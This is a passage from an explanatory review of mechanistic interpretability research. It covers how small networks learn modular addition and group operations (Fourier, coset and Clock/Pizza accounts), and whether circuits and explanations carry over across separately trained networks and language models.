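The network had largely built the general method before its test accuracy improved. During the plateau, leftover memorization still caused errors on new questions. Test accuracy alone would have shown no progress for thousands of epochs, then a jump.

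How long a network takes to generalize depends on the amount of training data. Networks that trained on at least 60 per cent of the questions generalized straight away, while those with 10 or 20 per cent still hadn't done so after 40,000 epochs. Barez and colleagues describe a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, which treats grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one that differ in how efficiently they use their weights. It predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when it trains further on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", the late improvement is only partial.

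Progress measures of this kind are less useful for forecasting. To compute them as described, researchers need the finished network to see which frequencies it uses. Nanda and colleagues mention getting around this by calculating excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. But researchers would still have to know that the network will use frequencies at all, and Nanda and colleagues had no theory of when the jump would come.

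### How complete is the explanation?

In their 2023 abstract, Nanda and colleagues claim to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. That is a fair description for the algorithm but less accurate for the network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the 2023 study never explained how the layer of neurons computes what the algorithm requires. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the outputs of 433 neurons and showed that the formulas could replace those outputs. They didn't show how each neuron's weights and its nonlinear function, which turns negative values into zero, produce that output.

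Listing what the layer does for every possible input would fill the gap, but the list would be no shorter than what it was supposed to explain. A complete explanation therefore has to state the level at which it is complete. This explanation covers the steps of the calculation and where in the network they happen, but only part of how the neurons carry them out.

Of the four tests of a theory, the result does best on unification. A formula with five frequencies accounts for over a million scores and helps explain the odd course of training. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) also showed, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, that the Fourier algorithm for addition is a special case of a method for a much larger class of mathematical operations.

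Explaining one network is weaker evidence about how other networks do the same task. Other algorithms could also do it, so the researchers had to train more networks to see whether those used circles too. Four networks that differed from the original only in random seed all used the Fourier algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies instead of five, and mostly different ones. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The researchers also found the algorithm in networks with two layers, other moduli and other amounts of training data. These results are good evidence that small transformers trained with weight decay tend to learn this algorithm, but they came from inspecting each network in turn.

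The explanation makes very good predictions about the network it describes, but that network has only 12,769 possible inputs, all of which the researchers could already check. For a network trained from a new seed, someone who knew these results could reasonably expect a handful of frequencies but couldn't predict which ones.

The result largely fails the test of derivation. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (pressure against needlessly complex solutions), and they suspected that weight decay drives the circuit's formation. This is a good experimental lead, but they did not derive the circles from the conditions of training. The experiments that varied the amount of data show when a network will generalize, but they don't explain why it learns this algorithm.

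### Why the clearest cases are small and exact

Modular addition has several advantages that most tasks lack. Researchers can run the network on every possible input, including rare ones, and they know the correct answer to each. They could also use Fourier analysis, an existing tool for studying periodic patterns, and once Tom Lieberum, a co-author, had noticed such patterns in the network, it was fairly clear where to look. Nobody has an equivalent tool for most of what a language model does. Modular addition also takes only a single circuit, whereas larger models use many circuits, each of them larger.

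Ordinary addition is already harder. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers, a task with 10 billion possible questions. The model has to write the leftmost digit of the answer before it has worked out the digits to the right. According to their analysis, it calculates each digit from the matching pair of input digits and looks only two places to the right for a carry. It should therefore add 45 + 55 correctly but have trouble with 445 + 555, where a carry has to pass through several columns, and tests confirmed this weakness.

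That prediction is more impressive than any about the modular network because it identified a fault that ordinary testing could easily have missed. But the explanation is less complete, because Quirke and Barez hadn't worked out how the network computes the first two digits of the answer, and they assumed without testing that the neurons store a lookup table of 60 combinations. A second network with a different seed and training method had the same strengths and weaknesses, but two networks are a small sample.

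Small size alone doesn't make a network easy to explain. *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters* presents a collection of tiny models and concludes that the field isn't close to fully understanding them, at least by the paper's own standard. The modular addition transformer is over a hundred times larger, with more than 200,000 weights, but was still tractable, probably because its weights follow a pattern that existing mathematics could describe.

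In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reports that his team at Google DeepMind has shifted its focus from ambitious reverse engineering, which aims to explain a network completely, to problems that bear more directly on AI safety, and that it uses measurable tasks to check its progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing, and cites progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network.

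## Do networks trained on related arithmetic tasks learn one algorithm?

If networks also used something like the rotation method on related tasks, the explanation of modular addition would apply beyond addition. The related tasks come from the mathematics of groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing two in a row always amounts to a single operation from the set, and every operation can be undone. Additions modulo 113 form a group, since adding 20 and then 30 is the same as adding 50. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, since two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle. Unlike with addition, changing the order of two shuffles usually changes the result.

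Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine two elements of a group. They proposed a single algorithm for doing this in every finite group.

### Matrices in place of angles

The algorithm uses a representation, which assigns each element of the group a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For a shuffle of five cards, one option is a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that records where each card goes. For a number in modular addition, the matrix is 2 × 2 and rotates a point through the number's angle.

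Writing ρ(a) for the matrix of a, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), where ab is the combination of a and b.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal entries of the result.

The sum in step 3 is highest when c is the correct answer, because undoing c then cancels ab exactly. With the 5 × 5 tables, the sum is the number of cards that end up where they started, which is five for the correct answer and at most three for any other. With rotations, the sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score in the Fourier algorithm.

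Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, which are the ones that can't be broken down into smaller ones. Addition modulo 113 has a trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything, and the rest correspond to the 56 frequencies. The five-card shuffles have six non-trivial ones. The smallest, called the sign, is +1 for shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Two have four dimensions. One of these, the "standard" representation, is the 5 × 5 table with its trivial part removed.

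In their main network, the diagonal sums for the sign and standard representations alone explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Removing the matrix entries of the standard ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Chughtai and colleagues then trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are layered networks without attention, on seven groups. They used four random seeds for each combination of group and architecture and concluded that all the networks used the algorithm.

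The details varied considerably across 50 runs on the five-card shuffles. Networks most often used two representations, typically the sign and the standard one. Some used more, and some used five-dimensional ones, but none used the six-dimensional one. Networks reliably learned the sign first, but they did not learn the others in strict order of dimension. For reasons nobody could explain, they also learned the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one, even though the other performs better for weights of the same total size.

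Chughtai and colleagues described this as evidence for weak universality, the idea that networks share underlying principles but apply them somewhat arbitrarily, and against strong universality, the idea that they form the same features and circuits. A researcher studying a new network would know the possible circuits but not which of them to expect.

### Sorting shuffles by where a card goes

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture, training 128 networks on five-card shuffles and 100 on six-card shuffles. They concluded instead that neurons sort shuffles into cosets.

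The shuffles that leave the card in position 5 where it is form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. The shuffles that move that card to position 1 form a coset of this subgroup, as do those that move it to position 2, and so on. The cosets divide the 120 shuffles into five sets of 24.

One kind of neuron indicates whether two shuffles together move the card in position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle moves it to some position, and the second fills position 1 with the card from some position. The answer is yes if those two positions are the same. The neuron adds one number for each shuffle:

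| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle fills position 1 from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when the positions match. The neuron then turns negative totals into zero, so it also outputs zero for some mismatches, but a partner neuron with all the signs reversed gives a positive output for those. There are 25 combinations of a starting and a finishing position, and knowing whether the positions match for each one identifies the shuffle. Other neurons sort the shuffles by less familiar subgroups in much the same way.

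When Stander and colleagues deleted every neuron that didn't fit the pattern, 126 of the 128 five-card networks kept the same accuracy and the other two fell to 99 and 98 per cent. They also replaced the neurons' nonlinear function with the absolute value, which lets a single neuron register every mismatch. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this kind of improvement, but in their view the matrix account doesn't.

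They found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional sign. They could also explain why the scores had looked like diagonal sums. On their account, a candidate scores higher the more cosets it shares with the right answer. For the cosets above, the number shared is the number of cards the two shuffles send to the same place, which is also the diagonal sum of the 5 × 5 table. So it would be hard to tell from the scores alone which algorithm the networks used.

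### A reconciliation, for half of the networks

Both teams had studied the same task and supported their explanations with ablations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that each team had found part of a larger structure.

In the weights of networks trained on four-card shuffles, Wu and colleagues found vectors that point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each shuffle's matrix turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. For five cards, the corresponding figure has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions.

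Each neuron belongs to a pair of corners, u and u′. For inputs x and y, the circuit's score for a candidate z is

score(z) = −Σ [u · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)u′] × ReLU[v · (u − u′)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of corners, v is a fixed direction and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If z is right, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the operation that does nothing, and the first bracket becomes u · u′. This is largest when u and u′ are the same corner, but then the second bracket is zero. With a wrong answer, the matrix moves u′ to a different corner, so large products can turn up in terms that count, and the minus sign lowers the score.

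Both earlier findings follow from this structure. The part of a neuron's input that comes from x is a combination of entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. This part also depends only on how x moves one corner, so it is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a single neuron's input weights, these two observations together are equivalent to their own. The earlier accounts did not explain how the neurons fit together.

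The new account also solves the puzzle about the two four-dimensional representations. A complete circuit for the standard one needs at least five corners, and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs ten corners and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, ranking by number of corners matches the ranking by frequency in the earlier 50 runs, whereas ranking by number of dimensions does not. This explanation came after the fact, but it covers a pattern that Wu and colleagues hadn't set out to fit.

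They tested the explanation more strictly than the earlier teams had tested theirs, by turning it into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how much higher the right answer scores than any other. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the right answer's margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. A good explanation should make the proof faster to compute than trying every input.

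On 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, the method took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues traced many of these failures to networks that did not fully match the explanation, for example because they left out some pairs of corners. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

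When they tried to build such a proof from the coset account alone, it guaranteed 0 per cent accuracy for every network. This isn't strong evidence against the account, since they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when translating it into a proof. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction, which is more troubling. Although those interventions could have refuted the coset account, passing them only weakly supports it.

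### Clock and Pizza

Meanwhile, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) complicated the original result on addition. It described two different procedures in networks trained to add modulo 59, naming the familiar one the Clock and the other the Pizza. The Clock is so called because it adds angles, as a person does when working out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

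A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, at half the summed angle, and all pairs with the same sum share that line. The network then works out which "slice" of the circle the midpoint is in. For one frequency, with w = 2πk/59, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

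Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the slices are hard to tell apart. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For the sum 0 + 29, the extra factors are about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, so frequency 3 contributes almost nothing, but the other two still contribute. The network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with those three.

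The Clock relies on attention to multiply, whereas the Pizza only needs absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied how much the attention could respond to the input, from not at all to fully. As they increased it, one-layer transformers that represented numbers on circles switched fairly sharply from mostly learning the Pizza to mostly learning the Clock. In wider networks, the switch required stronger attention. Some networks may combine the two procedures.

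These results are evidence against a single algorithm at the level of the circuit. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers even arranged their numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the others mostly unexplained.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that these networks do share an algorithm, but at a more abstract level. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. The numbers 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 meet the first condition, and 4, 9 and 14 meet the second, so the number must be 14.

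Each set of numbers with the same remainder is a coset. This method works because 15 is 3 × 5, but 113 is prime and can't be split up this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. With modulus 113 and frequency 14, neighbours on the circle differ by 8, and with frequency 35 they differ by 42. If the right answer is 50, the numbers within two steps of it are:

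- frequency 14: 34, 42, **50**, 58, 66
- frequency 35: 79, 8, **50**, 92, 21

Again, only one number is in both sets. Real neurons are less selective because a cosine is positive over half its cycle. An approximate coset can therefore include about half of the 113 numbers, and the neuron's activity decreases with distance from the centre. The network adds scores from several frequencies instead of taking the strict intersection of sets.

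Clock and Pizza both follow the template: they use a small number of frequencies, on the order of the logarithm of the modulus, and for each frequency they have neurons that pick out approximate cosets containing the answer. Pizza's extra factor is the same for every candidate answer c, so it changes how much a frequency contributes but not which candidates it scores highest.

McCracken and colleagues also re-examined the embeddings that didn't look circular. They found that the plots had combined two different frequencies. Each frequency has its own circle, but plotting one axis from each can produce a line or a looping curve. This explains the odd shapes, but not everything the network does with the embeddings.

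They tested MLPs and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. For each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, they trained ten networks and replaced the networks' neurons with fitted waves. All ten kept perfect accuracy over a large range of settings. Simple waves in a and b were enough in the first layer, but deeper layers of transformers often needed waves in a + b as well.

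They also varied the modulus, from 3 to 4,999 for MLPs and from 7 to 4,013 for transformers, including primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. In all three types of network, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

Their bound on the number of frequencies suggests why so few can be enough. For modulus 113, a 90 per cent chance of success and a margin parameter δ of 0.1, it requires

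m > (2 ln 113 − 2 ln 0.2) / (ln(π/0.1) − 1) ≈ 5.2.

Six frequencies are therefore enough for a lead of more than 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. At modulus 4,999, the same formula gives 8.3, so nine would be enough. The formula gives a sufficient number of randomly drawn frequencies, so a network can use fewer, as several of Nanda and colleagues' networks did. The derivation also uses approximations, and McCracken and colleagues call it a heuristic, so the 90 per cent is an estimate.

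### Does the template exclude anything?

A template loose enough to fit every finding is not very informative, and parts of this one are very loose. An approximate coset can be any length. Every cosine is positive on some run of neighbouring numbers, so the theorem that wave-like neurons activate on approximate cosets adds little to the observation that they are wave-like. The corresponding claim about later layers is even weaker, because a sum of waves can reproduce any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112.

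But McCracken and colleagues also made claims that could have proved false. If the networks had relied on a lookup table, replacing their neurons with a few simple waves would have ruined their accuracy. The number of frequencies could also have grown in proportion to the modulus, as it does in MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding. These networks use every available frequency, and the number available is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number used to a handful.

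McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus could be factored, but this prediction failed. Although networks adding modulo 66 showed some preference for exact cosets, they often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, along with others that did not. The researchers proposed the approximate version in response, so its fit to those networks is weak evidence for it. Results across other moduli and depths are stronger evidence.

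The logarithmic growth is a real regularity, but the theory only partly explains it. The bound shows that a few frequencies would be enough, but it doesn't show that training will stop at a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why the shallow MLPs go on to use every frequency. The bound also has two adjustable parameters, so it predicts the shape of the curve much better than its height. Setting δ to about 0.156 and the chance of success to 50 per cent, for example, gives m > ln n, or m > 4.7 for modulus 113.

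McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group use cosets or approximate cosets, but they tested only modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues' account for permutations. All 100 networks Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that were constant on cosets, including the half they couldn't explain. So finding cosets in networks trained on another group would not show that those networks combine them in the same way. McCracken and colleagues say that the groups between modular addition and the full set of permutations have yet to be explored. The symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides are obvious candidates, because Chughtai and colleagues have already trained networks on both.

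## When do two networks have the same circuit?

As with the coset neurons, two networks can share parts without clearly sharing a circuit. Comparing their weights one by one doesn't show whether the circuit is the same. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights into and out of each, leaves the outputs unchanged, because the next layer adds up the same products in a different order. The 512 neurons of the modular addition network have 512! possible orders, and training doesn't favour any of them. The order of attention heads within a layer is just as arbitrary.

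Researchers can get around this by matching neurons that behave alike. But two networks may also do the same task by different methods. To check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, one network could sort the list while another looked for duplicates. Whether two methods count as different can also depend on the level of description. Clock and Pizza are two procedures at one level and a single algorithm at a more abstract one. Researchers who claim that two circuits are the same therefore need to specify in what respect.

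### Five kinds of sameness

Biological networks that do the same job often differ in their details, so neuroscientists compare cells by the genes they express, their function, the timing of their activity and their connections. Trott borrows this approach from neurophysiology and proposes five "axes of correspondence" for neural networks. The examples below show what a claim about induction heads would look like on each axis.

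| Axis | What matches | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job a component does | Both models have heads that continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. |
| Developmental | When it forms in training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens in both models. |
| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | The heads are about halfway through the layers in both models. |
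| Relational | Its connections to other components | The heads use the output of a previous-token head in both models. |
| Configurational | Its geometry | The heads' weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights in both models. |

Two networks can match on one axis but not on another. Clock and Pizza networks both arrange numbers on circles, which is a configurational match, but they use the circles differently.

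Trott thinks that induction heads match well across networks on the first four axes. The relational match is less impressive than it looks, because researchers define an induction head partly by its connection to a previous-token head. He thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing. The other axes provide extra evidence and help describe how circuits with the same function differ.

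### Regular timing, irregular position

Trott applied two of the axes to a very simple component, the "1-back head", which attends from each token to the one before it. He used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, because its developers released several versions of the same architecture trained from different random seeds, along with checkpoints (copies saved during training). He examined 16 checkpoints of each model, with nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same data.

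He gave every model sentences from ten English stories. For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, he calculated

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1),

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to token j. R is therefore the head's average attention to the previous token. He averaged this over the sentences and recorded the highest value that any head in the model reached at each checkpoint.

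The timing was very regular. Strong 1-back attention typically appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models, using only the training step (on a logarithmic scale), explained 95 per cent of the variance. On this curve, the onset falls between about 512 and 2,000 steps. Larger models consistently had a slightly earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak than the curve predicts.

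Position was less consistent. In the smallest models, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, there was some evidence of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers attended less to previous tokens on average. Trott also tried another measure, comparing a head's attention to the previous token with its attention to the current one. This gave essentially the same results for timing but not for position.

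The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any quantity that starts low, rises once and levels off will fit a shared curve well if it rises at about the same time in every model. The real finding is the shared timing, which would let someone predict roughly when a tenth seed will develop a 1-back head, though not exactly where. But the models all belonged to the Pythia family and were trained on the same data, so the timing could be specific to Pythia's training rather than typical of transformers.

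Trott also measured only where the heads attend. He didn't remove any of them to see what the models could no longer do, and he acknowledges that their function remains untested. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the heads develop in the same way across models, but it leaves open whether they have the same function, which is the one kind of sameness he considers necessary.

### What would justify a general claim?

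The nine seeds are a sample from a fairly clear population: all the networks that the same architecture and data would produce from different seeds. When language models differ in more than their seed, it is unclear what population a sample of them would represent. Developers train models for particular research or commercial purposes, so even a study of every released model would cover an unrepresentative part of what is possible. Cognitive scientists have a similar problem because they have long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialized countries, but they at least know that their population is people. For language models, Trott lists size, depth, training data and initial weights as factors that could matter, but gives no rule for which ones matter for a given circuit.

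He suggests that a good sign of progress would be a typology, or "phylogeny", of models that predicts which pairs will share which mechanisms, and on which axes. Until such a typology exists, researchers need another way to justify extending a finding from one model to another.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw on causal inference and ask researchers to state four things: the exact quantity they want to know (the estimand), the interventions that would reveal it, the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well (the equivalence class), and the conditions under which the result carries over to a new setting (its transportability).

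Their running example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. Different kinds of evidence support different claims:

- If certain activations predict refusal, a researcher can say that the layer contains information about it, but not that the model computes refusal there.
- If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that the intervention works under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that it acts on the only refusal mechanism, or that it will work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.
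- To say that a different activation would have made the model refuse one particular prompt, the researcher also needs assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method established. They call these potential gaps because a word like "encodes" may be a convention of the field rather than a deliberate causal claim.

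By their standard, Trott's quantity is an observation about attention. A researcher who wanted to claim that 1-back heads play the same causal role in a new seed could define the estimand as the drop in accuracy on repeated sequences when the strongest 1-back head is removed. The researcher would then have to argue that this drop varies little across seeds.

This practice is useful, but it doesn't provide the argument. Joshi and colleagues mostly discuss whether findings hold for new prompts, and mention transfer to other models only briefly. Knowing which differences between networks are safe to ignore would already require a fair amount of theory.

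Hu and colleagues recommend searching for invariants, the aspects of an explanation that stay the same across seeds, model sizes and other conditions. If the algorithm stays the same while the components that carry it out change, researchers should describe the mechanism at the level of the algorithm. Hu and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in language models and of a similar one in sparse autoencoders, where individual features can change between training runs while the subspaces they occupy (the sets of directions they jointly cover) remain reproducible. On this view, the choice of neurons, features or circuits as the thing to explain is a hypothesis, which researchers should revise if it doesn't hold up.

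A search for invariants can succeed too easily, because any two networks that add modulo 113 are the same at a sufficiently abstract level. An invariant has to rule something out, which was also the worry about approximate cosets. A pattern that holds in every network tested could still be an accident, like every member of a school board being bald. Hu and colleagues' approach is probably better for finding candidate generalizations, and Joshi and colleagues' for working out why one should hold in the next network.

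### Several explanations of one network

So far, we have assumed for convenience that each network has one correct explanation, which researchers can compare with another network's. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a quantity that can have only one value given the data and assumptions.

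Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". An explanation has to identify which operations the network uses and where in the network they happen.

Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits before trying to interpret them, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they read each neuron as a logical operation, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

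They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activity with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 minimal ways to map them onto the network. The resulting explanations mostly conflict, because they involve different steps or place the same steps in different parts of the network.

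As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

Some of this multiplicity may be fairly harmless. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers on its own, which is a weaker test than completeness, and many of the 85 circuits probably overlap. But choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps two minimal explanations, so no criterion that respects the symmetry can favor one over the other. A general theory can leave out which of two interchangeable neurons does a job, but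 the difference between two algorithms that both pass the test is harder to leave out.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might not have the same problem, but there is now some evidence that they do, at least for circuits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, but the words ranged from rare to common.

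The circuits for rare and common words had different structures, but the models may still use the same mechanism for both. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of words also helped with the others. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method samples from a set of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they ran them on six small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

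Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that different choices of analysis can produce very different circuits for the same task in the same network. He searched for the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, and varied seven choices in the analysis, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections, and their functional agreement was barely better than chance. About 48 per cent of the circuits were mainly in early layers and 44 per cent mainly in late ones.

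This is a single-author preprint on one model and one task. It also doesn't directly contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the inputs but kept the search method fixed. Different methods may pick out parts of the model that do different things, even if repeated runs of one method find interchangeable circuits.

### Comparing networks without a unique explanation

Suppose researchers extract one circuit from each of two networks and the circuits look different. The networks may work differently, or they may contain similar sets of circuits from which the search picked different ones. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers should repeat the search within each network and check whether the circuits differ more between networks than within them. Bayat Makou and colleagues also suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

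Whether two networks have similar circuits is also ambiguous. If thousands of explanations fit one network, a researcher can easily find one that also fits another network. For example, two algorithms fit the XOR network, so a researcher could match it with a network that uses either one.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare networks without first deciding what algorithm they use. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To apply this to networks A and B, they make variants of each by altering components that don't affect the task. They then check whether A's internal activity is more similar to its own variant's or to B's, and do the same for B. If the networks share an interpretation, the two outcomes should be about equally likely, which gives a score near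 1. If each network is always more similar to its own variant, the score is 0.

They first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks from each. Pairs of networks from the same program had high similarity scores. Pairs from different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting network scored 0.01, so the method seems to detect degrees of similarity.

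Sun and Toneva then used their method on the sentences about two people, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. To use the method, researchers must already have found the circuit, because otherwise it's unclear which components they can safely alter. They don't have to interpret the circuit, but it's still uncertain which circuit they should start from.

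One reply is that we may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions from different starting points. Williams and colleagues, who are explanatory pluralists, reject the idea that a network must have one true decomposition.

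This reply works well when the explanations answer different questions or always make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues excluded the first case by holding the question and the type of explanation fixed. But explanations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on others, as Joshi and colleagues argue against the pragmatic view. Passing a test justifies confidence beyond it only to the extent that the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that anyone who claims to have found the algorithm a network really uses needs evidence that singles it out.

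A general theory needs predictions about other networks more than it needs a unique explanation of each one. Such predictions could help with the identifiability problem, because explanations that fit one network equally well may lead to different predictions about other networks trained the same way. For example, Wu and colleagues' account of the group networks gained support from a pattern across 50 training runs that a single network could not have shown.

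## How far do separately trained language models share circuits?

Any prediction about an unexamined network assumes that it has something in common with the networks researchers have already explained. In 2020, Olah and colleagues stated the universality hypothesis as the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They knew that finding correlated neurons in two networks would not establish this, because different features, such as a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, can be active on many of the same photographs. A proper test would check whether the same feature forms in many models, and then whether the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours in each one.

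The group networks Chughtai and colleagues studied supported the weak form of the universality hypothesis (shared principles) but not the strong form (the same features and circuits). Olah and colleagues thought that if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They also allowed for an intermediate case, where some lessons carry over and others have to be learned afresh for each model. Language models seem to fit this case, so the useful question is which lessons carry over.

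### One architecture, fifty seeds

The cleanest test changes only the random seed between training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran it in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* on 26 configurations of small GPT-like models. Twenty-four of these combined two, four or eight layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer and one of two optimizers (rules for updating the weights). Half of these 24 had only attention heads, without the layers of neurons that normally follow. The researchers trained each of the 24 configurations 50 times on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two were 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, each trained five times on 9 billion tokens.

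To find out which heads corresponded, the researchers compared attention patterns. For a given text, a head's pattern is the table of all its attention shares A(i, j), as in Trott's measure. The tokens are the same for every model, which makes the tables directly comparable. The similarity of heads g and h on one text is the cosine

Σ A_g(i, j) A_h(i, j) / (‖A_g‖ × ‖A_h‖),

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Bali and colleagues averaged this over 100 texts, took the best match among the heads in the same layer of the second model, and averaged again over all the other retrainings. A head with a stability of 1 has an exact counterpart in every retraining.

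In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, about 0.70 in layer 5, and higher again in the last layers. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches came from the same or a similar depth.

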